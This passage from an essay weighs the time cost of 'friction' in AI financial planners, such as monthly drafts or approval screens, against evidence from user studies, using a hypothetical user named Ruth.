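The obvious objection to most of these arrangements is that people use planners to avoid this sort of work. At $30 an hour, the extra 23 minutes a month cost Ruth $138 a year. If a planner insisted on a draft every month, she might switch to one that didn't, and companies know this. Schrage accepts that agents that "simply do things" may win in the market, and he would reserve his tools for consequential decisions.

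The evidence that people dislike friction is weaker than one might expect. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment found the forcing designs more complex, but they didn't find the task harder or clearly like the system less. They did tend to rate the designs that best protected them from bad advice lower. Ghosh and colleagues found no difference in overall mental workload between people who had to answer questions and those who didn't. But all these participants were paid, and they weren't dealing with everyday pressures such as a sick child or a bus to catch.

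Friction might also widen the gaps between people. Buçinca and colleagues compared participants who enjoy demanding thinking with those who enjoy it less. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups about equally to find the right ingredient, but only the first group also clearly improved at choosing the best replacement. The experiment didn't measure how busy people were, but someone with two jobs has fewer spare minutes than Ruth and less money to absorb a mistake, so she could lose out with or without friction.

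The Argentine results strengthen this objection. Without AI, people with less education scored 0.55 standard deviations below those with more, and with AI the gap fell to 0.14. Making the assistant harder to use could take away a benefit from less educated people, who gain the most from it.

A planner can take less of the user's time by requiring effort only where it is likely to matter. The MIT summary mentions research by Renee Gosline, which found that well-placed friction improves results with little loss of efficiency. If Ruth wrote a draft once a quarter and approved finished plans in between, the extra time would cost her $46 a year. The planner could also require more thought when she sets up a standing transfer than when she buys a present. An approval screen that put last month's dining bill next to the proposed limit would take her only a few seconds to read.
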